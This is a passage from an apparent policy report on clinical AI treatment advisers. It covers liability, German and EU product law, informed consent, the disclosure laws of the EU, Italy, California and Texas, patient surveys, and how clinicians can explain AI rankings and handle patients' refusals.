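Santangelo and colleagues would divide responsibility according to control. Developers control the training data and updates, hospitals control staffing and local testing, and clinicians control the final plan. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA's framework also gives each group distinct duties. But jurors may not divide blame that way. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

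Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, borrow the phrase "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a machine's mistakes. They imagine a clinic that buys a system for planning cancer treatment, tells its physicians only to review the output, and gives them more patients because reviewing is quick. The physicians soon approve nearly everything. A rule that held them liable for errors the clinic had left them no time to find would be hard to defend, and holding the clinic liable would give it a reason to change the schedule.

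There are practical objections. A patient may struggle to prove a fault inside a model that even its developer can't fully explain. The developer can also argue that someone at the hospital entered the wrong disease stage. Hospitals say they can't see the flaws in these systems either, and they want vendors to monitor performance. The device makers' trade group opposes monitoring duties out of proportion to a product's risk. If hospitals were liable only for software they required clinicians to use, they could avoid liability by calling it optional while still expecting everyone to use it.

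A hospital's contract with an AI vendor could also make it pay for the vendor's mistakes. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which make one party cover the other's legal losses.

### Writing down the reason

A hospital can start documenting overrides without waiting for new legislation. Santangelo and colleagues advise clinicians to record why they depart from the system's advice. Dr. Parker's note on the lung-clot patient would help her defense because it gives medical facts and the patient's preference. A note that read only "Disagree with AI" would not help and might suggest that she had barely considered the advice.

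If only overrides need a note, however, following the system becomes the easier choice for a tired clinician. The hospital could ask for a one-line note whenever the clinician's first plan differs from the system's advice, whichever one she follows. Notes also take time, and a patient's lawyer can read them. None of the mock-jury experiments tested the effect of a written reason, so how it would affect a verdict is unknown.

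The hospital should also save the software version, the facts staff entered and the system's advice, because the system may give a different answer by the time anyone sues. The EU AI Act will require hospitals to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, which is far too short for a lawsuit that takes years. Results from the hospital's own tests may also be useful, given how mock jurors responded to error rates. But they could hurt the defense of a clinician who overrode the system in a group of patients where it had proved more reliable than her colleagues.

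### How Germany differs

A German patient must generally prove the same things as an American one, but no lay jury decides the case. Judges examine the evidence more actively and routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion on the standard of care often decides the outcome. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore also gave their ovarian cancer case to 248 German physicians.

The physicians were more lenient than the American laypeople. They rated the nonstandard dose just as reasonable as the standard one when the AI had recommended it (6.07 and 6.03). Overriding the AI scored lower, at 5.79 for giving the standard dose and 5.31 for giving the nonstandard one. Replacing the jury with medical experts therefore might not free clinicians from the pressure to agree with the software. However, the physicians all came from academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience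 than the experts courts appoint.

German law on developers' liability will soon change, along with the rest of the EU's, under a revised Product Liability Directive that covers products reaching the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and a patient injured by defective software does not have to prove that its maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive leaves the negligence of doctors and hospitals to national law, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025. The new rules should help patients most when a system makes a clear error, such as recommending a drug to which the record lists an allergy. A patient would find it much harder to prove a defect when the system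 recommended a treatment that many oncologists would have chosen.

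## Whether patients must be told

A hospital can tell a patient that his clinicians use an AI treatment adviser, tell him what it recommended, or ask his consent before anyone uses it. People often argue about these as one question, although the answers can differ. The oncologist treating the 71-year-old man with stomach cancer could explain both of his options, the single drug and the two-drug combination, without mentioning that software ranked the combination first. A line about AI on the hospital's intake form would tell him about the software but not his options.

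The word "consent" also covers several things. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the patient consents to the treatment, whether AI's role matters to that consent, and whether the use of the patient's data is lawful. A man who agrees to chemotherapy hasn't agreed to let the hospital send his records to a software company.

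### Informed consent and the reasonable patient

Informed consent law requires a doctor to tell the patient the facts that matter to a treatment decision, including the treatment's risks and the reasonable alternatives. Lawyers call these facts *material*. The leading American case, *Canterbury v. Spence*, arose from a 1959 back operation in Washington, D.C. The surgeon did not tell the patient, 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury, about a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and never fully recovered the use of his legs.

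In 1972, a federal appeals court ruled that medical custom did not determine what a surgeon should have disclosed to his patient. Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding whether to accept the treatment. About half the states use a version of this test. Most of the others apply a standard based on what a reasonable doctor would have disclosed, so a doctor in those states who doesn't tell patients about AI is fairly safe from liability as long as her colleagues don't tell theirs either.

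The *Canterbury* test was about the dangers of an operation, and a court would have to stretch it to cover the tools used to make a recommendation. A patient who sues must also show that a reasonable person who knew the missing fact would have refused the treatment, and that the treatment caused an injury. If the man with stomach cancer takes the combination and gets a severe infection, his lawyer would have to argue that he would have refused the drugs had he known that software ranked them first. That is hard to believe if his oncologist also recommended them and warned him about infections.

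Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that there is little case law and that current doctrine doesn't necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases. Her exceptions include cases where the patient asks directly or where AI's role is material to a surgical or treatment decision. The second exception could cover much of what an AI treatment adviser does, so a hospital shouldn't rely too heavily on "most cases".

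### Reasons to tell patients

In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, Rodriguez (2026) describes a hypothetical patient waiting for an MRI result. A trusted doctor tells the patient there is no tumor and signs the report. Weeks later, the patient learns that an algorithm had reached that conclusion.

A patient who isn't told that an algorithm helped choose his treatment has a grievance even if the algorithm was right. Few patients can judge the evidence for a cancer drug, so they judge the person who recommends it. A patient who thinks his oncologist worked out the plan herself may be relying on a false belief.

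One argument against having to tell patients is that they are choosing between treatments, and that a doctor who endorses a plan takes responsibility for it however she reached it. This argument is good when she has checked the advice and can defend the plan from the evidence, but it is weak for a hospital like UB Songdo in Mongolia, where no oncologist checked Watson's suggestions and patients were in effect taking a computer's advice.

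Giacobello (2025), in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, puts more weight on opacity. She describes AI as a third party in the relationship between doctor and patient. She argues that doctors can't explain a decision shaped by a system whose logic they can't inspect, and that patient autonomy then risks losing its substance. But a patient mainly needs the reasons for the treatment, and a doctor can usually give those from trials and the patient's condition, without knowing how the software reached its answer. Giacobello's argument is stronger when the software's ranking is the doctor's only reason for recommending a treatment. The doctor should then tell the patient so, or find out more before recommending anything.

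Not telling patients may also weaken their trust, since a patient who discovers the software afterward may wonder what else the hospital left out. Most patients seem to want to know. In a single-center survey reported in *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, by Briody, Singh and colleagues, 96% of respondents wanted to be told if AI interpreted their scans.

A more practical reason is that patients can catch mistakes. If the man with stomach cancer hears that a program recommended the combination from his records, he may ask whether it took into account that he gets breathless on the stairs. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues consider this in their framework for deciding what to disclose. According to Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary, one factor is whether the patient has a "meaningful opportunity to exercise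 agency", either by opting out of the AI tool or by acting differently once told. Mello and her colleagues would tell patients when AI drafted an email, for instance, because they may then be more likely to question something odd.

According to the commentary, this is hard to reconcile with their case against broad disclosure. If patients can usefully check an AI-written email, they can presumably do the same for an AI-written treatment plan, where an error could do more harm. The oncologist should ask the man about his breathing whether or not he is told about the AI, but people forget, and it takes him little effort to raise it himself.

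### Reasons against a general duty

Doctors don't usually tell patients about many of the aids that affect their treatment. Stanford Law School's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes three examples from Mello and colleagues: automatic readers of heart tracings, risk calculators that follow fixed rules, and summaries from UpToDate, an online medical reference. If an oncologist needn't mention the UpToDate page that persuaded her, it seems inconsistent to make her mention an AI answer drawn from the same trials.

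The harder it is for a clinician to check the software's output, the more the patient depends on the software and the stronger the case for telling him. A cardiologist can see within seconds whether software has misread a heart tracing, but an oncologist can't tell at a glance that a ranking of two second-line regimens is wrong. Whether the software tailors its output to one patient is a less useful distinction. It separates an AI adviser, which reads one patient's record and picks a drug for him, from UpToDate, which gives every reader the same page. But heart-tracing software also interprets one patient's results.

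Another objection is that patients would be told too much. Hospitals may use AI to schedule visits, write notes, sort scans and draft letters, and a duty to announce all of it would produce a list that nobody reads. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) raise a similar concern about "banner blindness", in which people stop paying attention to notices. The man with stomach cancer also has perhaps half an hour to take in how long he might live, what each option would do to him and how many of his days it would take up. These are strong reasons not to announce every use of AI, but they give little reason to omit one sentence about the system that recommended his chemotherapy.

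Some patients may also refuse good care for poor reasons. A man might turn down the better treatment because "a computer chose it", and he could die sooner. In 1972, the *Canterbury* court let doctors withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient, but not information that might merely lead him to refuse treatment the doctor thinks he needs. A doctor who expects a patient to refuse for a poor reason can address it, for example by explaining that she reviewed the recommendation and agrees with it.

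A hospital can accept the strongest arguments on both sides by requiring disclosure only when AI gives advice on one patient's treatment. The arguments for disclosure are most convincing in that case, while those against it are most convincing for background software and general look-ups.

### The Algorithmic Disclosure Rule

Rodriguez proposes a rule of roughly this kind, the Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, which would require a doctor to acknowledge AI when it goes from "background tool to meaningful participant" in a judgment about diagnosis or treatment. The doctor would not have to explain how the model works. Patients would not get a veto over AI, and hospitals would not have to offer care without it. Rodriguez suggests that the rule could be put into practice through professional bodies, hospitals, product labels and patient decision aids, so a hospital could adopt it without waiting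 for a court.

Rodriguez argues that AI's judgment is itself a material fact under the *Canterbury* test. Courts already treat the decision-maker's identity and role as relevant to consent when one surgeon replaces another, a trainee takes part, or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. The comparison with replacing a surgeon is loose, because a patient whose oncologist reads an AI recommendation is still treated by the oncologist he agreed to. The outsourced scan is closer, because the patient's own doctor may be passing on someone else's judgment. The argument therefore gets stronger as the clinician contributes less of her own judgment.

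It is hard to decide when AI has taken part in a patient's care. Software that moves a scan up a radiologist's queue may change only when she reads it. But if the software moves a scan to the bottom and she reads it at the end of a long shift, it may also affect what she sees.

A question to a reference tool can fall on either side. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, held focus groups with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston and found that doctors used OpenEvidence as a kind of "nonjudgmental colleague". A general question to such a colleague is a look-up and a request for one patient's plan is a second opinion, but many real questions are somewhere between the two. (Clinicians and patient advocates in these groups differed over whether to notify patients at all, although only two of the participants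 were patient advocates.)

Clinicians often can't know whether they would have decided differently without the software. An oncologist who read its ranking before forming a view has no independent opinion to compare with her final one. Even one who wrote her plan first may have become more confident when the software agreed, and so skipped a phone call she would otherwise have made.

A hospital would do better with a disclosure rule that doesn't depend on clinicians remembering how they reached a decision. It could require disclosure whenever software used the patient's details to recommend a treatment before the clinician made the final decision. This rule would cover some cases in which the advice made no difference, but telling a patient unnecessarily takes only a sentence and does little harm. The rule would exclude general look-ups, queue sorting and billing.

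### What the law requires now

| Law | In force since | What triggers it | Does it reach advice only the clinician sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2, 2026 | A person deals directly with an AI system | No |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | October 10, 2025 | Use of AI in health care | On its wording, yes |
| California, Assembly Bill 3030 | January 1, 2025 | Generative AI writes a message about the patient's health, and no licensed professional reviews it | No |
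| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 | September 1, 2025 | A practitioner uses AI for recommendations based on the patient's record | Yes |
| Texas, House Bill 149 | January 1, 2026 | AI "used in relation to" care | Disputed |

None of these provisions requires anyone to tell the patient what the system recommended, or to get his consent to its use.

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are AI. A patient who asks a hospital chatbot about chemotherapy must therefore get a notice. The rule doesn't cover a patient whose oncologist reads an AI recommendation and then talks to him, because the European Commission doesn't count output that another person passes on as direct interaction. The Commission also exempts systems that only trained health professionals use to support diagnosis and suggest treatments, reasoning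 that those users obviously know they are dealing with software. This exemption doesn't determine what clinicians must tell their patients.

A hospital must still tell patients that they are using a chatbot even if a nurse has the power to step in. It doesn't have to tell them if the nurse properly reviews each answer and sends it herself. The guidelines don't bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

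Under another EU provision, a hospital must inform people when a high-risk AI system helps to make decisions about them. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official copy of the Act's duties for organizations that use high-risk AI, sets out this duty, which starts on December 2, 2027. It applies to treatment software only if the software has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage. Treatment software is usually high-risk because it is a medical device of class IIa or above, according to MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's coordination group on medical devices.

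**Italy.** Article 7 of *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) is much broader. It gives the person concerned a right to be informed about the use of AI technologies. It doesn't require direct interaction with the AI, so on a plain reading it includes advice that only the doctor sees. The same article treats AI as support for choosing therapy and always leaves the decision to doctors.

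Article 3 of the same law, however, rules out new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU AI Act, so a hospital could argue that it owes patients only what Article 50(1) requires. But the right in Article 7 would then rarely apply in hospitals, where most AI output reaches patients through staff. An Italian hospital would be unwise to rely on that argument. The law doesn't specify when or how to inform the patient, so a general notice might be enough.

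California's Assembly Bill 3030 covers messages to patients. A hospital or clinic that uses generative AI to write or speak to a patient about their health must include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. The notice isn't required if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. This law would therefore not require an oncologist to mention AI if she adopted an AI adviser's treatment plan and sent the patient a letter that AI drafted and she reviewed.

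**Texas.** The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* lets a practitioner use AI for recommendations on a "course of treatment based on a patient's medical record" but requires her to disclose that use to her patients. A general question about current treatment that includes nothing from the record is probably outside the rule, though the wording isn't perfectly clear. Penalties go up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and a regulator can suspend the license of someone who breaks the law three times. The law doesn't specify wording or a deadline for the disclosure.

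The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the codified text of House Bill 149, requires a provider to give notice whenever AI is "used in relation to" a health care service or treatment. The notice is due by the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The required message is confusing because it must tell the patient that he is *interacting* with an AI system, which would be false for a patient who has only spoken to his oncologist.

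Texas organizations have resolved the mismatch differently. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* reads the bill as applying when the patient interacts with AI. *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT, reads it as covering any AI used in the patient's treatment. Senate Bill 1188 separately requires disclosure for AI that advises on treatment, so the disagreement matters more for the deadline and the fines than for whether to tell the patient.

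Only the state attorney general can sue under House Bill 149, and he must first allow 60 days to fix the violation. Fines then run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it doesn't. It isn't clear how a hospital could cure a failure to give notice before treatment once the treatment has ended. The safe course in Texas is to give notice before treatment in every case and describe accurately how the clinician used the system.

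### Whether to ask for consent

A serious argument for asking permission first is that some patients object to AI on principle or don't want software reading their records, and if they are told afterward, they can no longer refuse.

On the other hand, hospitals don't ask for separate consent before a doctor phones a colleague or a laboratory runs a blood sample through a machine. A patient who refuses AI advice may lose a check that would have caught an error, and asking for a separate signature could make routine advice look like an experiment. Refusals are also getting harder to honor as vendors build AI advisers into the electronic record, because the software may have processed a patient's history before the patient arrives.

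The better default is to tell patients early that AI advises on treatment and to respect a refusal of its use where possible, without asking everyone to sign a consent form. If the hospital can't switch the system off for one patient, staff should tell the patient that rather than offer a choice that doesn't exist.

Formal consent is appropriate when the use is research. Koliou and colleagues report that legal analyses from the United States, Britain and Germany treat existing consent law as able to handle experimental use, and that doctors may have to disclose more while a tool is experimental or in transition. An adviser that the hospital has never tested on second-line stomach cancer is close to experimental if the oncologist wants to follow its ranking, but not if she only uses it to find papers.

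### If the system agreed, changed the plan or was overridden

*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) describes a doctor who advises a man to have his prostate removed rather than have the cancer monitored. The doctor doesn't mention that an AI system recommended surgery after analyzing his age, tumor size and other details in his record. Cohen asks whether it would matter if the doctor had instead overruled the system without telling the patient.

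In Texas, Senate Bill 1188 requires a clinician who uses an AI system to tell the patient so, whether she followed its recommendation or overruled it, because the duty depends only on use. She need not reveal what the system recommended. Italy's Article 7, read plainly, works the same way. In California, and under Article 50(1) in the rest of the EU, she need not disclose the use or the recommendation. Whether she has an ethical duty to tell the patient, or a duty under the *Canterbury* test, depends much more on whether she followed the advice.

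**The system agreed with her.** If she had already written down a plan for surgery, the patient would have heard the same recommendation without the software, so its role is unlikely to be material to his choice. Under the Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, the software could count as a background tool. If she saw its answer before forming her own, she can't rely on either conclusion, because she can't be sure what she would have advised without it. In either case, it is enough to mention briefly that she used the system.

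A clinician should be more careful if she wants to use the AI's agreement with her plan to persuade a patient. "The computer agrees with me" is a claim about how strong the evidence is, and the patient can judge it only if she also tells him how often the system is right for patients like him and whether it had seen her plan before it answered.

**The system changed her mind.** The case for disclosure is strongest here, and the Algorithmic Disclosure Rule clearly applies. She had intended to recommend monitoring and now recommends surgery. Monitoring was a reasonable option before she consulted the software and probably still is, so ordinary consent law already requires her to describe it as an alternative. She should also explain what changed. If the software pointed her to a biopsy result she had overlooked, she should explain the result and need only mention the software. If she switched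 because the software ranked surgery first and she trusts it, its ranking is part of her reason, and a reasonable patient would want to know that before agreeing to have his prostate removed.

**She overrode the system.** The Algorithmic Disclosure Rule is least clear here. Software can hardly be called a meaningful participant in a judgment that rejected its advice, yet the patient may care a good deal that a system his hospital trusts recommended something else. The *Canterbury* test is more useful because it depends on the option itself, whether that came from software, a colleague or a textbook. If the system's choice was a reasonable alternative, she must describe it. If the system recommended a drug to which he is allergic, there is no alternative to describe, and reporting the mistake would only frighten him.

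Whether she must also tell the patient that the software ranked the other option first depends on how reliable that ranking is. If the hospital's own tests show that the software is usually right in disagreements over similar patients, its ranking is evidence against her plan, and a reasonable patient would want to hear it along with her reasons for disagreeing. If nobody has tested it on such patients, as with the man who has second-line stomach cancer, the ranking gives the patient very little information. His oncologist must describe the two-drug combination fairly, including the extra days in the clinic, but she could leave out that the software ranked it first without depriving him of anything he needs to choose. She should still tell him that she consulted the software, and give him its answer if he asks.

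## What to tell patients, and how they respond

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* describes a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults. Forty-six percent were unsure whether a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 16% said one had, and 37% said none had. Of those who said yes, 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how their providers had used it, which is between 3% and 4% of all adults.

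Many of the 37% are probably mistaken. In the American Medical Association's survey, 72% of physicians used at least one kind of AI, although patients would never notice some of those uses, such as help with billing codes.

### What people told the pollsters

The table shortens the questions in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) and adds two results from the same survey, reported in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026).

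| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How important is it that a provider tells you about using AI in your care? | Extremely or very, 72%; somewhat, 16%; not too or not at all, 7% |
| Should a provider tell you if AI helps make a diagnosis? | Yes, 81%; no, 10% |
| Should a provider tell you if AI schedules an appointment? | Yes, 56%; no, 33% |
| Would you like more say over AI in your care? | More say, 63%; comfortable with current say, 21% |
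| Are you comfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment in your own care? | Comfortable, 30%; uncomfortable, 60% |
| Will AI in diagnosis and treatment make patients' health better or worse? | Better, 37%; worse, 36%; little difference, 26% |

Pew asked half the sample, 1,737 people, about six particular tasks. Treatment advice was not one of them, so the 81% for diagnosis is the nearest figure. Respondents also lose nothing by saying yes, and more than half wanted to be told even about scheduling. The answers show that people want to know, but not how many notices they would read or whether anyone would choose a different treatment afterward.

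*Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half of Americans in Gallup's November 2026 survey were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. That is higher than Pew's 30% for AI that helps a doctor, although letting AI make the decisions would seem to require more trust. The promise of an override probably explains part of the difference. In Pew's survey, too, 52% accepted AI translation for patients only if a person did the final review, and 26% accepted it without one. But Pew and Gallup asked different people different questions, so we can't use the gap between their results to measure how much patients value oversight.

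Survey answers vary with the wording of the question. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in four people are comfortable with their doctor's use of AI. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. A hospital that wants to know what its own patients think should ask them about its actual arrangement, in which software suggests a treatment and an oncologist decides.

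National averages may also misrepresent a cancer clinic's patients, who are mostly older. Yam and colleagues found that 42% of adults 65 and over expected AI to improve patients' health and 26% expected it to make patients' health worse. Among those under 30, the figures were 31% and 45%. Older people wanted to be told about AI at least as much, though, and 76% called it highly important that a provider do so.

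### Whether telling patients changes what they do

People often act differently from how they expect to, so a survey can't settle this. Healthcare Dive describes a 2019 experiment in which Boston University researchers offered students a health assessment. The share of students who accepted was 40% when they heard that a doctor would do it and 26% when they heard that a computer would.

That is a large drop, but those students would have had a computer instead of a doctor. The 71-year-old man with stomach cancer keeps his oncologist whatever software she consults. The experiment is also older than the language models that many patients now use themselves. In a survey at Gil Medical Center, most patients who saw Watson's screen thought better of the hospital afterwards. This is weak evidence too, but it suggests that patients may accept a computer more readily when it assists their doctors.

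A hospital needs an experiment that gives every patient the same plan from the same oncologist. One group would be told nothing about software, a second would be told that software had suggested the plan, and a third would also be told that the oncologist had checked the suggestion and agreed with it. Comparing the second and third groups would measure the effect of the oncologist's endorsement. The researchers should record whether patients accepted the treatment, how much they trusted it, and what they thought of the oncologist, since a patient could accept the treatment and still think less of her.

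Such a trial has to be large. If 90% of patients normally accept a plan and disclosure cuts that to 85%, the researchers would need about 680 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A hospital with 600 cancer patients a year would take more than three years to fill the three groups. Online volunteers reading about an imaginary patient are much quicker to recruit, but they aren't ill and won't have to take the drugs.

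### Notices, forms, conversations and printouts

*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinicians tell patients whether a language model is involved, what it does, whether their information leaves the institution, how far a person reviews the output, and what remains uncertain. No single form of disclosure explains all of these points well.

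| Form | What the patient learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General notice at intake | The hospital uses AI, and where the data go | Nothing about this patient's treatment; easy to ignore |
| Line in the consent form | AI advised on this treatment | Usually comes after the patient has made up his mind |
| Spoken explanation | What the system did in this case, who checked it, and how reliable it is | Depends on the clinician's time and candor |
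| The system's full output | Everything the system wrote | Mixes sound advice with errors the patient can't spot |

The spoken explanation should be the default for treatment advice, because it is the only one of the four that lets the patient ask a question and get an answer. It need not take more than a minute. The general notice is still useful because a patient who objects to software reading his record has to hear about it beforehand. A line in the consent form is mainly useful as a record that somebody told the patient.

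A printout of the AI's advice can be the hardest option for patients to understand, though it seems the most honest. In the breast cancer study by Buonaiuto and colleagues, GPT-4o gave at least one faulty reference in up to 28% of cases. An oncologist may recognize a bad reference, but a patient reading at home will probably take it for proof. A hospital should give the printout to a patient who asks, with the clinician's corrections written on it.

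### The error rate to quote

Patients will want to know how often the system is wrong, and the obvious answer can mislead them. Suppose all 600 patients in the earlier illustration, where the specialist and the system were equally accurate, have colon cancer.

The system is wrong for 10 patients in 100 overall. When it agrees with the specialist, both are wrong for about 6 in 100, and when they disagree, it is wrong for 50 in 100. A patient who hears only "it's wrong 10 times in 100" during a disagreement will conclude that his oncologist is almost certainly mistaken, when the odds are even. The oncologist needs to give him the error rate for his situation.

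If the system and the oncologist agree, she could say:

> "I recommend these two drugs because they lower the chance of your cancer coming back. After I wrote that plan, I asked a computer program that our hospital uses, and it suggested the same drugs. For colon cancer, the program picks the worse treatment for about 10 patients in 100. When it agrees with us, we're both wrong for about 6 in 100, so its agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that the plan is right. Is there anything about your health or your daily life that might change the plan?"

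For a disagreement, suppose the patient is 74 and already has numb feet from diabetes:

> "You have two reasonable choices. One is a single drug, which you take as tablets at home. The other adds a second drug through a drip. That may lower the chance of the cancer coming back a little further, but it can cause numbness that doesn't go away. Your feet are already numb, so I'd choose the tablets. Our computer program ranked the two-drug option first, and I made sure it had the information about your feet. For colon cancer, it's wrong for about 10 patients in 100. But when its advice differs from ours, it's wrong about half the time, and so are we. How would you feel about more numbness?"

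The words "and so are we" are uncomfortable to say, but leaving them out would make an even comparison seem to favor the doctor. The hospital must take these rates from its own graded cases of that cancer. If it has checked only 50 cases, the doctor should say so. For second-line treatment of stomach cancer, where nobody has tested the system, she could say, "We don't know how often the program is right for people in your situation, so I don't rely on its ranking."

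### Showing a recommendation the doctor rejects

Informed consent already requires a doctor to describe a reasonable alternative, wherever the idea came from. The open question is whether the doctor should also tell the patient that the software recommended it.

A patient who is told that the software and the doctor differ may know why. He might say that he stopped a drug last year, or that his daughter can drive him to the clinic after all. Hiding the software's ranking is also getting impractical. Many patients can read their notes online, and if a hospital asks doctors to record their reasons for an override, those notes will include the rejected option. A patient who hasn't been told about it may find it there with nobody to explain it.

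The main danger is that patients will give the ranking too much weight, whether they trust AI or distrust it. About as many people in Pew's survey expected AI to worsen patients' health as to improve it. A man may choose or reject the combination because a computer ranked it first, without having learned anything about the drugs.

Showing patients a weak system's choice could harm them. In Bangkok, specialists rejected exactly one of the two treatments, Watson's or the clinicians', in 66 comparisons, and Watson had the better option in 19 of those. If the clinicians had shown all 66 patients both choices and a fifth had switched to Watson's at random, about four would have gained and about nine would have lost. If the system were usually right when it disagreed with clinicians, the same switching would help more patients than it hurt.

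Those numbers apply better to medical mistakes than to differences in what patients value. A patient who sides with the software because she prefers an extra month of life to fewer days in the clinic hasn't made an error. The clinician should therefore find out why he and the system disagree before he raises the disagreement with the patient.

If a patient has already seen an AI recommendation that would be dangerous for him, his doctor should explain the mistake. When both treatments are reasonable, she should tell him how the AI ranks them if it has proved reliable in similar disagreements. If its ranking is untested, she can wait for him to ask. An untested ranking can't help him choose, and it may distract him from the survival estimates and side effects that can. Some people will find waiting too protective, because it withholds something he might be curious about.

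The doctor should first describe what each treatment would do to the patient, then ask what he cares about, and only then mention the AI's ranking, so that he has some basis for disagreeing with it. He may still choose the option she rejected. If it is a reasonable treatment, she should give it or refer him to someone who will, but he can't oblige her to give a treatment she considers unsafe just because the AI recommended it.

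### When a patient says no to AI

Temsah and colleagues argue that a refusal carries more or less weight depending on the interest behind it. Two objections deserve particular respect.

The first objection is that the patient's information would leave the hospital. He has a strong claim to control who receives his records, but a doctor can respect that and still use some kinds of AI. Some models, including the one behind CORA, can run on the hospital's own computers. If the hospital has such a system and the patient accepts it, this objection no longer applies.

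The second objection is that nobody has tested the system on people like him. Temsah and colleagues point out that patients from groups missing from the test data may have good grounds for refusing, and that a hospital should not treat them as merely uninformed. The hospital also loses little by honoring this objection, because if it has no results for patients like him, it should already be giving the system's ranking little weight.

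Other patients dislike having a machine influence their doctor at all. Temsah and colleagues doubt that autonomy gives patients an unlimited right to decide which tools a clinician may use to think through a case. They compare the software to a trainee who takes part in an operation, whose role the patient has an interest in knowing. They admit, though, that software is harder to separate from the rest of the patient's care.

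They are right to doubt it. An oncologist can't forget what she learned from an AI answer about last week's patient, and nobody expects her to stop using textbooks because a patient asks. But she can decline to ask the AI for a plan for this man. Removing his name from the question doesn't fully settle the matter. "Second-line treatment for a breathless 71-year-old with stomach cancer" reveals little about him to the vendor, but it is still a request for his treatment plan. She can ask it if he objects only to sharing his data, but if he objects to the AI's influence, asking would break her promise. She has to find out which he means before she agrees.

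She should also tell him what he would lose by refusing. In the earlier calculation, a strong adviser added about 19 points to a generalist's accuracy but only about 2, perhaps none, to a specialist's. A patient therefore loses very little by refusing if he has a specialist, but a good deal if the only doctor that night is a generalist. In that case, the best response to his refusal is to phone a specialist.

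The hospital does not have to meet every request to avoid AI. Temsah and colleagues distinguish asking staff to stop doing something from asking staff and systems to do it another way. A patient can reasonably ask a doctor not to run the AI adviser. It is harder to justify building separate records and clinics without AI, because other patients would lose the staff time. Whatever the hospital agrees to, the doctor should write down exactly which uses of AI she will avoid and which she can't, and the patient should not wait longer for an appointment because he refused.

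### Advice from the patient's own chatbot

Some patients will have consulted AI before their doctor does. In Pew's survey, 51% of adults used chatbots, and 44% of those users had asked about treatments, or about 22% of all adults. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use grew most among first-time users and people 45 and older, the ages at which cancer becomes more common.

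Most patients who use AI don't seem to treat its answers as settled. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 59% of people who use AI for health information do research before seeing a doctor, but only 4% strongly trust its accuracy. A patient who brings in a printout is therefore more likely to be asking a question than challenging the doctor. But roughly two in ten had turned to AI because a provider had ignored or dismissed them, according to a San Mateo Daily Journal article on Gallup's findings. An oncologist who dismisses the printout would confirm these patients' reason for using AI.

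Other patients act on AI's answer without consulting a clinician. Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million adults have skipped a visit to a provider after using AI. In a survey by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 51% of adults said they had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. At each visit, a cancer clinic should ask whether the patient has changed or stopped any treatment since the previous visit, and whether AI advice contributed to that decision.

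When a patient brings in a chatbot's recommendation, the most useful thing to ask is what he typed, because it may include facts missing from his record. The man with stomach cancer may have told his chatbot about his breathlessness and his dread of hospital, but left out his kidney tests because he didn't have them. The hospital's adviser may have had the kidney tests but nothing about his wishes. If the chatbot suggested the single drug and the adviser suggested the combination, the recommendations may differ only because they were based on different information.

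He may also have told the chatbot which answer he hoped for. Lopez and colleagues found that models often repeated the diagnoses and plans in a clinician's notes, and a patient's stated preference could well have a similar effect. For the same reason, the oncologist shouldn't paste the chatbot's advice into the hospital's system before asking for its recommendation. If the two then agree, the system may have repeated the chatbot's advice. They may also agree because they run on the same model.

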